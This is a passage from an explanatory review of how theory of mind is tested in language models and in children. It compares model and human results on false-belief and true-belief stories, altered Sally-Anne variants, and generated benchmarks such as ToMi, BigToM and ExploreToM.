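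GPT-4's 0% on the "on" stories therefore comes from only seven stories, so its true success rate could be as high as about 40%. Random guessing would still get about half of these questions right, so GPT-4's errors weren't random. It consistently gave the wrong place, and Shapira and colleagues got similar answers when they repeated the test.

The original-place rule predicts a score of zero on all four kinds of altered story, but GPT-4 matches that prediction on only two. Assuming that it always named one of the two places, GPT-4 named the original one in 97.5% of the false-belief stories and in 16.7% of those where someone told the character about the move. The difference gives a sensitivity of 0.81 to what the character had been told, compared with about zero to whether the character could see through the containers.

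Newer models scored lower than davinci-002 on three kinds of story, which Shapira and colleagues describe as a decline, but davinci-002 may not have been any better at tracking beliefs. On the corrected ToMi questions, it named the object's current place three times out of four whether or not the character knew about the move, and a model that always names the current place gets every altered story here right. The newer models may have scored lower because they shifted towards naming the original place. That shift can't explain all their results, though, because they also improved on the stories where someone tells the character about the move, and the right answer there is the current place.

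None of this is visible in the overall averages. Across all 183 stories, including the unexpected-contents ones, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, davinci-002 76% and davinci-003 79%.

### A learned pattern

Ullman suspects that the model picked up a pattern from Sally-Anne stories in its training text, and Shapira and colleagues broadly agree. The question about Mark fits that explanation, since nothing in the story is hard to picture or infer, yet davinci-003 gave the answer that would be right for John. It would also explain why newer models do better on the original stories and worse on close copies, if those models had seen more such stories.

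A pattern learned from Sally-Anne stories explains GPT-4's results less well. The pattern should also have misled GPT-4 when someone told the character about the move, but it mostly didn't. One can add exceptions for characters who hear the news and for the person who moved the object, but with enough exceptions, the explanation is no longer that GPT-4 learned one story.

### From looking to knowing

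Perhaps the models could follow beliefs but lacked one particular step in the reasoning. Pi and colleagues looked for the missing step in their SCALPEL experiments, using the unexpected-contents story about Anna. She finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The experiments used 14 such stories, and each model answered every version of each story 20 times.

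| What the text contains | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

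Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. This counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail these stories because they don't understand transparency, although Pi and colleagues note that the result doesn't completely rule it out. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but it was still below the 50% expected from guessing. The large gain came only when the story said that she recognizes the contents. This gain appeared in 13 of the 14 stories, counting one that GPT-4 had already answered perfectly, so it wasn't limited to a few stories.

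That last edit also makes the text longer, mentions Anna's mind and moves the label further from the question. To check whether any of these changes had produced the gain, Pi and colleagues tried two more edits on GPT-4. It scored 56% when Anna looks at the container and "visualizes" what is inside, and 27% when she looks at it and recognizes what the label says. A longer text and a mention of her mind may each help a bit, but both scores are well below 90%.

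The 27% is also 13 points lower than the score when Anna simply looks at the container. So directing her attention to the contents moved GPT-4's answers towards the contents, and directing it to the label moved them back towards the label. GPT-4 may be updating its picture of what Anna knows, but the results would look much the same if it just favored whichever thing the text had emphasized.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching, because their edited stories resemble Kosinski's originals no more closely than the stories the models failed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) makes a similar point, reporting that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

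This is only partly a defense of the models. As Pi and colleagues point out, going from "she is looking at it" to "she knows what it is" is arguably a central part of theory of mind. A model that needs the text to supply that step can use a character's belief once it has it, but doesn't reliably work out what the belief is. The experiment also doesn't explain failures on the transfer stories, which have no misleading label and so must have another cause.

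### Surprising endings and relevant details

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that, because people rarely write down what is obvious, a model trained on their writing may be biased toward surprising events. In most altered stories the character is right, which is unsurprising, so a model with this bias would tend to choose the ending in which the character goes to the wrong place.

No experiment has isolated this preference for surprises in the altered stories, and the existing scores fit it poorly. A story in which John finds the cat where Mark told him it was is as unsurprising as one in which he finds it in a transparent box, yet GPT-4 scored 83.3% on one kind of story and 0% on the other. Most of the models also did well on true-belief contents stories, where a bottle of beer has a label reading "beer". A preference for surprises could still contribute to the failures, but something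 else that differs between these cases must also play a part.

The other explanation is that training chat models to be helpful and follow instructions may lead them to treat every detail as important. A model might assume that a label matters because the story mentions it, even if the character can't read it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) develop this idea in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A child watching a puppet show can ignore most of what is on the stage, but a reader assumes that the writer had a reason for each sentence. Hu and colleagues imagine adding to the popcorn story that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Both facts are trivial, but a reader may wonder why anyone would mention them and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

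But the transparency of the bag is also a detail, and a rather odd one to include for no reason, so a reader who assumes that everything matters ought to notice it. The explanation works only if the model gives some details more weight than others, so it matters which other sentences are in the story.

### Items that point the wrong way

Some of those sentences mislead. In an example Hu and colleagues found in Adv-CSFB, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". An engineer finds the drive, her boss tells her to ignore the label, and she reads it anyway. The correct answer is that she expects audio, but a reader who has seen the word "confusingly" may already expect someone to be confused.

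The cat story has a similar problem because it still includes the line about John not knowing what happened. A model that answers "chest" in the transparent version may be relying on that line, since it is the most explicit statement about John's knowledge and the model can only infer that he sees the cat.

It is unclear how much of GPT-3.5's error this explains. Ullman reports that the error persisted when he added to the story that John carefully looks around the room, a detail that should have helped. The line also can't account for much of the failure on the question about Mark, who still knew where he had put the cat.

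### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argues that these failures should outweigh a much larger number of passes. Suppose a machine that is said to have learned multiplication answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to credit it with 99% success. The failure suggests that it memorized the small products, because a general method would work on large numbers too. He adds that people readily see minds where there are none, so researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind.

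The comparison with multiplication is a good one, but 213 × 261 is also harder than 5 × 5, and many people who know how to multiply would get it wrong without paper. Failing on the larger product is strong evidence against knowing how to multiply only if it requires nothing beyond the method that the smaller products were supposed to demonstrate. Ullman calls his alterations trivial and believes they meet this condition, but the SCALPEL results suggest that at least the transparent-container alteration requires more than belief tracking.

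In a passage that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces, Kosinski objects that Ullman selected two of the 40 tasks and designed eight true-belief stories that davinci-003 failed. Failures found by looking for them don't measure how often a model fails. They also don't prove that the model lacks an ability, since it may have lacked some other knowledge that the story required.

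Adv-CSFB largely answers the first half of this reply, because it does measure a rate, if a rough one. Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, provide another. They wrote seven new stories, three of them transfer stories, and altered them in up to ten ways, which gave 68 tasks with 16 questions each. Four open-weight models took the test. These are their scores per question, which include questions about where or what things really are:

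| Version | Llama 2 (70B) | Vicuna (33B) | Mixtral (8x7B) | Yi (34B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Transparent container | 73% | 54% | 71% | 73% |
| Changed preposition ("on" for "in") | 68% | 51% | 50% | 70% |
| Something changes by itself | 54% | 39% | 49% | 46% |

Transparent containers hardly affected three of the four models. The changed preposition lowered Mixtral's score by 25 points and Yi's by only six. The hardest alteration for all four was one Ullman hadn't tried, in which the world changes without anyone acting, as when green mangoes in a box ripen and turn red. These results look more like separate weaknesses that differ from model to model than a shared inability to reason about beliefs.

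Nickel and colleagues put more weight on the joint scores. No model answered all 16 questions correctly in more than 4.4% of the tasks, so the paper concludes that the models have no robust theory of mind. But three of the four models also failed every *unaltered* task by this measure. A model with Llama 2's overall accuracy of 74% would pass fewer than 1% of such tasks if its errors were random, so these joint scores are too close to zero to show which alterations matter.

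The second half of Kosinski's reply is harder to settle with a rate. GPT-4's scores on Adv-CSFB rule out two simple explanations. If it tracked beliefs in every situation and slipped 5% of the time, it would miss all seven "on" stories less than once in a billion attempts. If it followed the original-place rule and slipped equally often, it would almost never pass most of the stories in which someone tells the character about the move. The stories are alike, so both calculations exaggerate how unlikely the scores are, but neither result is borderline. An explanation between these two fits much better, such as a model that registers what characters do and hear but often not what they can see.

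Ullman is therefore right that the failures can't be dismissed by averaging them with the passes. They show that GPT-4's ability, whatever it was, didn't extend to some ordinary situations. They don't show that it passed the original stories by using a memorized pattern, a stronger conclusion that readers might draw from the multiplication example. Pang and colleagues recommend ruling out alternative explanations one by one, including associative learning, and building a case from many kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals and young children. That seems more promising than asking whether one failure outweighs a hundred passes.

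### The same answers or the same method?

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what it would mean for a model to have theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe the disagreement using a function. A person observes someone's actions, A, and infers their mental state, M, by a method f, so that f(A) = M. A model uses its own method, f′, and arrives at M′. We can then ask whether the model's answer matches the person's, M = M′, or whether its method does, f = f′.

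Two systems that use the same method will give the same answers, but systems that use different methods can also give the same answers. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a researcher puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is worthless for animals.

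This is also how Ullman answers a dilemma Kosinski posed in his first preprint. Kosinski argued that if models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children but not for a language model, because we already have reasons to think the two work differently. He holds that this position would remain reasonable even if a future model passed all his variations.

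One problem with this position is that if failures count against a model and passes don't count for it, no set of stories could ever show that the model tracks beliefs. Hu and colleagues accept something like this, and argue that researchers should compare computations instead of cataloguing behavior. They think much of the evidence conflicts because researchers are answering different questions. Most positive claims rest on models giving the same answers as humans, while most negative ones use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently.

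Researchers who alter a story are then looking for a case where f and f′ give different results. Finding one shows that the methods differ but not where, and the difference may lie in a part of the method that has little to do with minds. Hu and colleagues warn that as models improve, researchers will need trickier stories to make them fail, and trickier stories test more things at once. They recommend listing the extra demands of each story, adding controls for them, and comparing models with people's measured scores. People also make mistakes on altered stories. Ullman co-wrote the paper, which takes a noticeably more cautious view of alterations he had called trivial two years earlier.

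They also warn about "training away". If a company adds published failures to its training data, its model will pass those stories without having learned anything general, just as a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table can add each answer it gets wrong. They suggest testing open models that nobody updates between tests.

### Reasoning models on the altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tried to get around this problem by rewriting the alterations before giving them to newer models. Most of these were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. John's cat became Adu's flower, and the bag of popcorn became a shoe box with toys in it and a "nike shoes" label. A response earned full marks only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half marks if the model came close or corrected itself. The table gives the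 average over the two questions in each story:

| Model | See-through shoe box | Flower in a transparent container | Flower "on" a container | Someone phones Adu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

All five models got full marks on ordinary first-order Sally-Anne stories. The reasoning models also mostly handled the see-through shoe box, which needs picturing just as much as the two difficult alterations do. These scores don't fit very well with de Haan and colleagues' explanation that those two are difficult because the reader has to picture the scene.

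The wording seems a likelier reason for the difference. The shoe-box story includes the clause "so you can see what is inside" and has no line saying that a character doesn't know what happened. The story with the flower in a transparent container has such a line and lacks the clause. That line alone can't explain the failures, because it also appears in the phone-call story, which all the reasoning models got right. But the phone-call story also says that Adu believes the caller. These models apparently handled a misleading line correctly when the text also stated how Adu could learn the truth, and failed when they had to infer it. This is a guess based on only one story of each kind, but SCALPEL-style edits to the flower stories could test it.

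Reasoning did help Claude on the shoe-box stories. It got full marks on all six questions with reasoning and averaged 0.67 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in the box and writes the misleading label himself, but Claude without reasoning answered that he believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had the ability but didn't reliably find the right line of thought. They may be right, but being asked to explain an answer also hints that it was wrong, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that the question was fair.

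All these models are now well behind the leading ones, so their zeros don't set a limit on what current systems can do.

More reasoning doesn't always mean better belief tracking. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Kim, Sclar and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, including those of OpenAI's o3-mini at three settings for how long it reasons. Sensitivity and bias follow from the two scores if the model always named one of the two places:

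| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False-belief score | True-belief score | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Extra reasoning raised the model's false-belief score from mediocre to almost perfect only by making it name the original place more often. Its answers depended on what the character knew exactly as much as before. OpenAI's larger o1 instead improved on true-belief stories, from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort, which raised its sensitivity to what the character knew from 0.36 to 0.46. Its false-belief score was already 98.5% at low effort and barely changed.

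## Do children and adults also go wrong on true-belief stories?

Yes, many children start failing true-belief stories at about the age when they begin to pass false-belief ones, and don't pass them again until years later. Adults rarely fail a plain true-belief story, but they did badly on half of Ullman's alterations when researchers later gave them to people.

### A skill that seems to disappear

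Fabricius and colleagues predicted that children would start to fail true-belief stories at about four, and found this in three studies with 188 children. Children of this age watch a character see an object go from one box to another, and then predict that she will look in the first box. Estimates of when children recover differ. Fabricius puts it at around six or seven, while Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb…*, put it between eight and ten. Until then, they note, a child who does well on false-belief stories tends to do badly on true-belief stories, and vice versa.

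These children would simply seem to improve with age if they were tested only on false-belief stories, but when true-belief stories are added, a five-year-old's answers can look much like those of a language model that always names the object's original place.

### A rule about seeing, or a suspicious question?

Fabricius's explanation is perceptual access reasoning, the rule that whoever can't see an object doesn't know where it is and will get its location wrong. The Neuroscience News article *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs Until Age 6 or 7* describes a version of the story in which Maxi's mother never touches the chocolate. Maxi still can't see it when he comes back, so a child using the rule should say he will look in the empty box, while a child who names the original place would answer correctly.

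The rule doesn't make children fail every true-belief story. According to *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, three things make children more likely to reapply the rule and fail: the character leaves and returns after seeing the move, nobody reminds the child that the character saw it, and the question is where the character will look *first*.

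The rival explanation is that children understand belief but find the question odd. The child, the experimenter and the character have all just watched the flower go into the second box, yet the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. People don't usually ask what someone believes unless that person might be mistaken. So the child suspects a catch, looks for some way the character could be wrong, and names the other box. Three-year-olds answer correctly because they take the question literally. Older children also answer correctly, perhaps because school has accustomed them to questions with obvious answers. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?*, suggest that older children recover because they become more aware of how people use language.

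Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" pushed both adults and models towards answering with the object's original place. On the second explanation, merely asking a five-year-old about a belief has a similar effect.

A third possibility is that children doubt whether the character noticed what happened in front of her. Huemer, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *The knowledge ("true belief") error in 4- to 6-year-old children*, studied the error in 95 Austrian children and asked when children think people are aware of what they have in view. An earlier conference abstract, *The ‘True Belief Error’ in 4- to 6-Year-Old Children* (Huemer, Gruber and colleagues, 2019), reports that the error vanished once the researchers made sure the character had the relevant knowledge. Test writers face the same issue when they choose between "John was in the room" and "John watched".

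### Making the question less odd

If the question is the problem, changing how the experimenter asks it should help, even when the character has seen the same things. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tested this in seven experiments with four- to seven-year-olds. The children had no difficulty when the experimenter warned them that a "baby question" was coming, or when the test involved no spoken question. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, a review, reports that they also did much better when the true-belief stories came before the false-belief ones.

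The seeing rule doesn't easily explain the effects of the warning and the change of order, because neither affects what the character can see. In *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks…* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), children had no trouble answering an equally obvious question that wasn't about anyone's mind. Either explanation could account for this, because such a question doesn't hint at a mistaken belief, and a rule about seeing doesn't apply to it.

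Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, made the story harder by adding a second character who missed the move, so the children had to track one true belief and one false one. The children did much better. It makes sense to ask what each character will do when one of them is mistaken.

### Testing both explanations at once

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, combined the two approaches in one experiment with 165 children aged four to seven. Each child watched an ordinary false-belief story by video call, then two true-belief stories that had the same plot as each other but different characters and objects.

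Half the children saw a story in which the cat watched someone move the flower, left and came back. They were asked where she would look first. The others saw a version without the three features that Fabricius blames. The cat was away earlier but returned in time to watch the move, the experimenter reminded the child that the cat had seen it, and the question didn't include "first". In each half, some children also saw a cow who missed the move, and had to answer about both animals.

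The main results cover the 117 children who had passed the ordinary false-belief story:

| True-belief story | Seeing rule predicts | Odd-question account predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat leaves after the move, no cow | fail | fail | 20% correct |
| Cat stays after the move, no cow | pass | fail, unless the other changes help | above chance |
| Cat leaves after the move, cow is mistaken | fail | pass | above chance |
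| Cat stays after the move, cow is mistaken | pass | pass | above chance |

Across all four versions, the children answered 72% of the true-belief questions correctly. If the groups were about equal in size, children must have averaged about 90% on the three easier versions.

The third row matters most. Neither the cat nor the cow can see the flower when they come back, so a child using the seeing rule should say that both will look in the old box, which is wrong for the cat. A child answering from reality would be right about the cat but wrong about the cow. But the children answered both questions correctly much more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

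Fabricius replied in 2026 that averaging the results hid a difference between ages. In his reanalysis of this version, the oldest children, at about seven and a half, were right about the cat 90% of the time, but children of about four and a half were right only 55% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who failed the ordinary false-belief story, whereas the puzzle is why children who *pass* that story fail the true-belief one. Among children who passed the false-belief story, every age group was at least 75% correct on the true-belief one.

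Rakoczy and Schidelko are right about which children to count, but this leaves few children in each group. With 117 children spread over four versions and four age groups, each group has about seven on average, and the youngest groups probably have fewer. They acknowledge that their analysis of this version was formally exploratory, because they hadn't spelled out its importance when they registered the study.

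Children may also be able to pass the third version without understanding belief. A child could use the seeing rule to send the cow to the old box, then assume that two questions need two different answers and send the cat to the new one. A story in which both animals miss the move would reveal this strategy, because the correct answer would be the same for both.

The evidence favors the view that most of these children understand belief and that something about the usual true-belief test leads them to answer wrongly. The odd question may not be the only cause, since removing Fabricius's three features also helped. One of those features, the word "first", may itself be a phrasing problem, because it suggests that the first search will fail. Rakoczy and Schidelko are open to a compromise in which children have the concept of belief but sometimes use the seeing rule instead.

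If so, failing a true-belief story doesn't show that a child passed the false-belief one by following a rule, and the pair of tasks that Hedger and Fabricius recommend for sorting children would misclassify many five-year-olds. Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds also becomes less certain, because his averages for children come from false-belief tasks alone, while his full tasks include a story in which John watches the move, leaves and comes back. These children got that kind of story right only 20% of the time.

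### Why Bloom and German wanted to abandon the test

In 2000, Bloom and German described a more general version of this problem. The first of their two reasons for abandoning the false-belief task was that children need more than an understanding of belief to pass it. They also have to follow the plot and interpret the question correctly. Bloom and German were discussing failures on false-belief stories, but the argument applies at least as well to failures on true-belief stories. A child has to work out why an adult is asking the question, and a child who thinks harder about this may do worse.

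Their second reason is that the task measures too little. Understanding other people also includes knowing what they want and what they are trying to do, which children can do long before they can answer questions about Sally. Later researchers removed most of the language from the task and measured where children look, how long they look, or whether they help someone who is mistaken. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* argues that the failures on the original task still stand, and that success on the newer tests makes it more important to find out what stops children from answering correctly aloud.

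Bloom and German's first reason also applies to language models. Pi and colleagues cite it to support the idea that a model may fail an altered story because it misses some ordinary inference. Bloom and German's second reason implies that even a perfect score on a mixed set of transfer stories would reflect only a small part of theory of mind.

### Adults on plain and altered stories

Adults have little trouble with plain true-belief stories. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 13 cognitive tasks to people and 54 language models. People were right on 98.3% of false-belief stories and 98.8% of true-belief ones, while the models averaged 77.2% and 89.2%. Trott and colleagues' attentive readers scored lower, at 82.7% overall, so even adults' scores depend on the stories and the setting.

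Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found near-perfect scores for about 50 adults, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary set. The set included true-belief stories, but they don't rule out the original-place rule. In these stories, the second character moves a different object from the one the first character hid. The hidden object stays where it was, so the original place is the correct answer in both true-belief and false-belief stories. These controls do catch a model that names the last place mentioned, which is why Strachan and colleagues included them.

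In a separate experiment, Strachan and colleagues took Ullman's story about John's cat, added one about Lucy's orange juice and one about Grace's chocolate biscuits, and wrote all three in Ullman's four altered versions. They gave each story to about 50 people recruited online, 757 in total, and ran it 15 times on each model. Each person read only one story, so people couldn't learn from one version how to answer the next.

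In the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, adults did well when someone told the character about the move in advance and when the question was about the person who moved the object. They did badly when the containers were transparent and when "in" became "on". In both cases, they were likely to answer that the character would look where the character had left the object. The supplement charts the scores but doesn't give percentages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same two versions and also the one in which someone tells the character about the move. Llama 2 did about as poorly, but was consistently right about the person who moved the object.

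Strachan and colleagues point out that in the two versions people failed, Lucy can learn where the juice is only after she comes back into the kitchen. In the other two, the relevant character already knows before returning.

That may matter because of how the question is phrased. "When Lucy comes back home, where will she look for the orange juice?" can be taken to mean where she will head as she walks in, before she has seen anything. People also don't normally *look for* something in plain view, so the question implies that the juice is hidden. If adults reason like this, they are, much like the five-year-olds, trying to find a reading on which the question makes sense.

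Other details in the stories also suggest the wrong answer. All of the stories keep Ullman's line about the character not knowing what happened while they were away. That can't be the whole explanation, because adults did well on stories with the same line when someone had told the character about the move. The biscuit story adds that Grace *always* takes a biscuit from the same container when she visits, so readers have good reason to expect her to go there again out of habit. But the "on" stories say that the character looks around the room, and people still did badly. Nobody has yet tested people on versions of these stories edited one sentence at a time, as Pi and colleagues did with GPT-4.

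The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested also passed the phone-call story and mostly failed the transparent and "on" stories. Adults make mistakes on the same two alterations, which is another reason to suspect the wording.

### Do human errors excuse a model?

Strachan and colleagues ran this experiment because of a dispute with a reviewer, which is on record in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer complained that their new false-belief stories all followed the familiar Sally-Anne pattern, and offered a variation. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who only *thinks* about taking out their concert tickets while Anna is away. After Anna comes back, Beth moves the tickets from the side pocket to the front one. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that psychologists who had read too many Sally-Anne stories might slip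 up here too. (The story also never mentions that Anna was watching.)

In their reply, Strachan and colleagues questioned Ullman's premise that such changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM", which nobody had tested on people. The human results did not satisfy the reviewer, who, like Ullman, compared the test to multiplication and argued that people's mistakes on unfamiliar multiplication problems don't excuse a machine's. Models seemed much worse than people on these stories, and the two might fail for different reasons.

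The reviewer also rejected the excuse that the altered stories require knowledge of the physical world. The original story requires it too, since a reader has to know that Sally can't see into a room she has left. But adults pass the original story, so the physical knowledge it requires can't be much of an obstacle for them, whereas the knowledge required by the altered stories might be.

A human error rate doesn't excuse every failure by a model. GPT-4 failed when someone told Lucy about the move, but adults passed the same stories with the same misleading line, so GPT-4's failure is hard to blame on the wording. But adults can reason about beliefs, so if they often choose the "wrong" answer on the transparent and "on" stories, the answer key may be wrong, or the stories may depend on something besides belief.

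The earlier odds calculation assumed that a model that tracks beliefs fails a true-belief story only 5% of the time, so each failure divided the odds in favor of tracking by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Suppose instead that 60% of adults fail the story and that such a model fails just as often. The factor is then 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and the failure is hardly evidence against tracking. GPT-4's score of zero on the seven "on" stories in Adv-CSFB would also be less surprising, because a model that tracks beliefs would fail all seven about 3% of the time, instead of less than once in a billion attempts.

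The 60% is only an illustration, and a model may find a story difficult for different reasons than a person would. But the usual 5% is also an assumption, and the human results suggest that it is far too low for these two alterations. Without scores from adults who read the same stories in the same wording, we can't tell whether a model's error on a negative example comes from the model or from the story.

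## Can a mixed set also be passed by matching patterns?

A model can pass a mixed set by matching patterns if the true-belief and false-belief stories differ in some regular way besides what the character knows. Adding true-belief stories stops a model from passing by always naming the object's original place. But a program that generates thousands of stories can easily leave some other pattern in them, and a model trained on those stories may learn that pattern instead of how to track beliefs.

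### One shape for each kind of story

The earliest computer-generated sets had this problem. Grant and colleagues built one in 2017, with both true and false beliefs, to test a small neural network that answers questions about short texts. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, added second-order beliefs and the usual memory and reality questions. Their set, known as ToM-bAbI, has three kinds of story. Each begins with Anne and Sally in a kitchen with the milk in the fridge, and then follows its own fixed course:

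| Kind of story | What happens next | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| False belief | Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk | Fridge | Fridge |
| Second-order false belief | Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves, Sally comes back | Pantry | Fridge |

(Sally knows where the milk is when she comes back because all containers in this set are transparent.)

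Written out, the three stories have four, five and seven sentences, so a model could answer every question by counting sentences. It would answer that Sally will look in the first location if the story has five sentences, and in the second location otherwise.

Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of network on such stories. On an easy version of the test, with one story per text, the best run of each network scored 100%. The researchers then inserted unrelated sentences into the test stories, with about a one-in-ten chance before each original sentence, and the scores fell to between 88% and 96%. More than half of the test stories would have had no extra sentence, so if the networks still got those right, they failed on roughly 10% to 29% of the stories that did change. An irrelevant sentence shouldn't change the answer of a model that tracks Sally's belief, although it might disrupt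 a small network in other ways.

One network struggled to predict where Sally will look because the answer differs between the two kinds of story in which she leaves. In another check, the researchers changed the answer key so that both kinds had the same answer, which made the key wrong for one of them. The network then typically learned the key almost perfectly, so a false account of Sally's beliefs was easier for it to learn than the true one.

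### Spreading the answers and matching the stories

ToMi, which came out a year later, broke up these fixed shapes by shuffling the events. But in both sets the correct answer is always one of the last two containers, which are sometimes the only two. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses longer stories with five characters and about seven containers, and spreads the correct answers fairly evenly over the four quarters of the story (29%, 27%, 19% and 25%). This spread was useful because GPT-4 did better when the correct answer was the first or last container mentioned. In June 2023, GPT-4 got 58% of the questions right when it answered directly and 60% when it reasoned step by step.

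Spreading the answers didn't remove every shortcut. Zhong and colleagues' rule about when the outermost character left still scored 95% on Hi-ToM. GPT-4 scored much lower, which suggests that it wasn't using this rule, at least not consistently. A test can therefore contain a shortcut that a given model doesn't use.

In BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues built the true-belief and false-belief versions of each story from the same parts to try to remove accidental differences. They began with a causal template listing what a story needs: a setting, a goal, what the character first sees and believes, an event that changes things, and whether the character notices it. GPT-4 wrote a sentence for each part, and the researchers combined these into 25 versions of each of 200 stories.

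In the oat-milk story, for example, the true-belief version states that Noor, the barista, sees her coworker swap the oat milk for almond milk, and the false-belief version states that she doesn't. Everything else stays the same. The test can ask what she believes or what she will do. It can also leave out whether she noticed, describe what she did, and ask what she must have believed. These were the scores of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, without a solved example and without a sentence stating Noor's initial belief:

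| Question | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe? | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| What will she do? | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| What did she believe, judging by what she did? | 86% | 53% | 40% |

The matched versions rule out many shortcuts but leave an obvious one. A model can answer the first two kinds of question by naming the almond milk if the text says that Noor sees the swap and the oat milk if it says she doesn't. This is close to belief tracking, since Noor learns about the swap by seeing it, but the model only has to match one phrase rather than work out from the events what she could have seen.

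The last row removes that phrase, and GPT-4 did much worse. People found these questions hard too, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones, probably because the story leaves some doubt about what Noor noticed. Stating her initial belief also lowered GPT-4's true-belief score on the first question from 99% to 91%, although it doesn't change the correct answer.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

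A test writer can search for stories that a particular model gets wrong instead of trying to foresee every shortcut. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with a program called ExploreToM. It builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone something or watching in secret. After each action, it updates a record of where everything is and what each character believes, and it takes the correct answers from this record. A human reader checked 100 questions and agreed with 99 of the answers.

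The program adds three actions at a time and tests the model on each unfinished story. It then continues with the story that has the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the share of questions the model gets right, and h is a penalty of at most 0.1 for stories that are unlikely to meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. Suppose GPT-4o gets 40% of the questions right on one unfinished story, and half of the continuations the program samples would meet the requirements. Then f = 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. The program would extend this story before one with 60% right and no penalty.

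In one ExploreToM story, Brody enters the back room of a thrift store and moves a typewriter to a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches. Evelyn comes in, then Lucas, and Evelyn moves the typewriter to a plastic bin. Evelyn will search for it in the bin, and so would Brody and Lucas, because all three were in the room for the last move.

In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported scores as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. These are each model's lowest scores across 18 groups of stories, which the program had chosen because that same model failed them. This selection alone can produce a very low score. A model that guesses on four yes-or-no questions gets all four wrong one time in 16, so a search through 50 stories has a 96% chance of finding at least one on which it scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample from all the groups, which also included second-order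 questions, and 68% on stories that the program had found by testing Llama.

Many of the failures also had little to do with differing beliefs. About half the questions were like the one about Evelyn, where the answer would be the same for any character. The models did worse on these than on questions where the answer depends on the character. GPT-4o, for example, got 37% of the first kind right and 58% of the second. The low scores are therefore at least as much evidence that the models have trouble keeping track of events as that they have trouble with beliefs.

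Sclar and colleagues also generated 1,000 stories at random, using only the actions that ToMi allows. In at least 78% of them, every character had the same beliefs, so a reader could answer every question just by tracking the object. A mixed set needs a deliberate balance of true and false beliefs, or a reader can answer most of its questions by giving the object's actual location.

### What training on belief stories teaches

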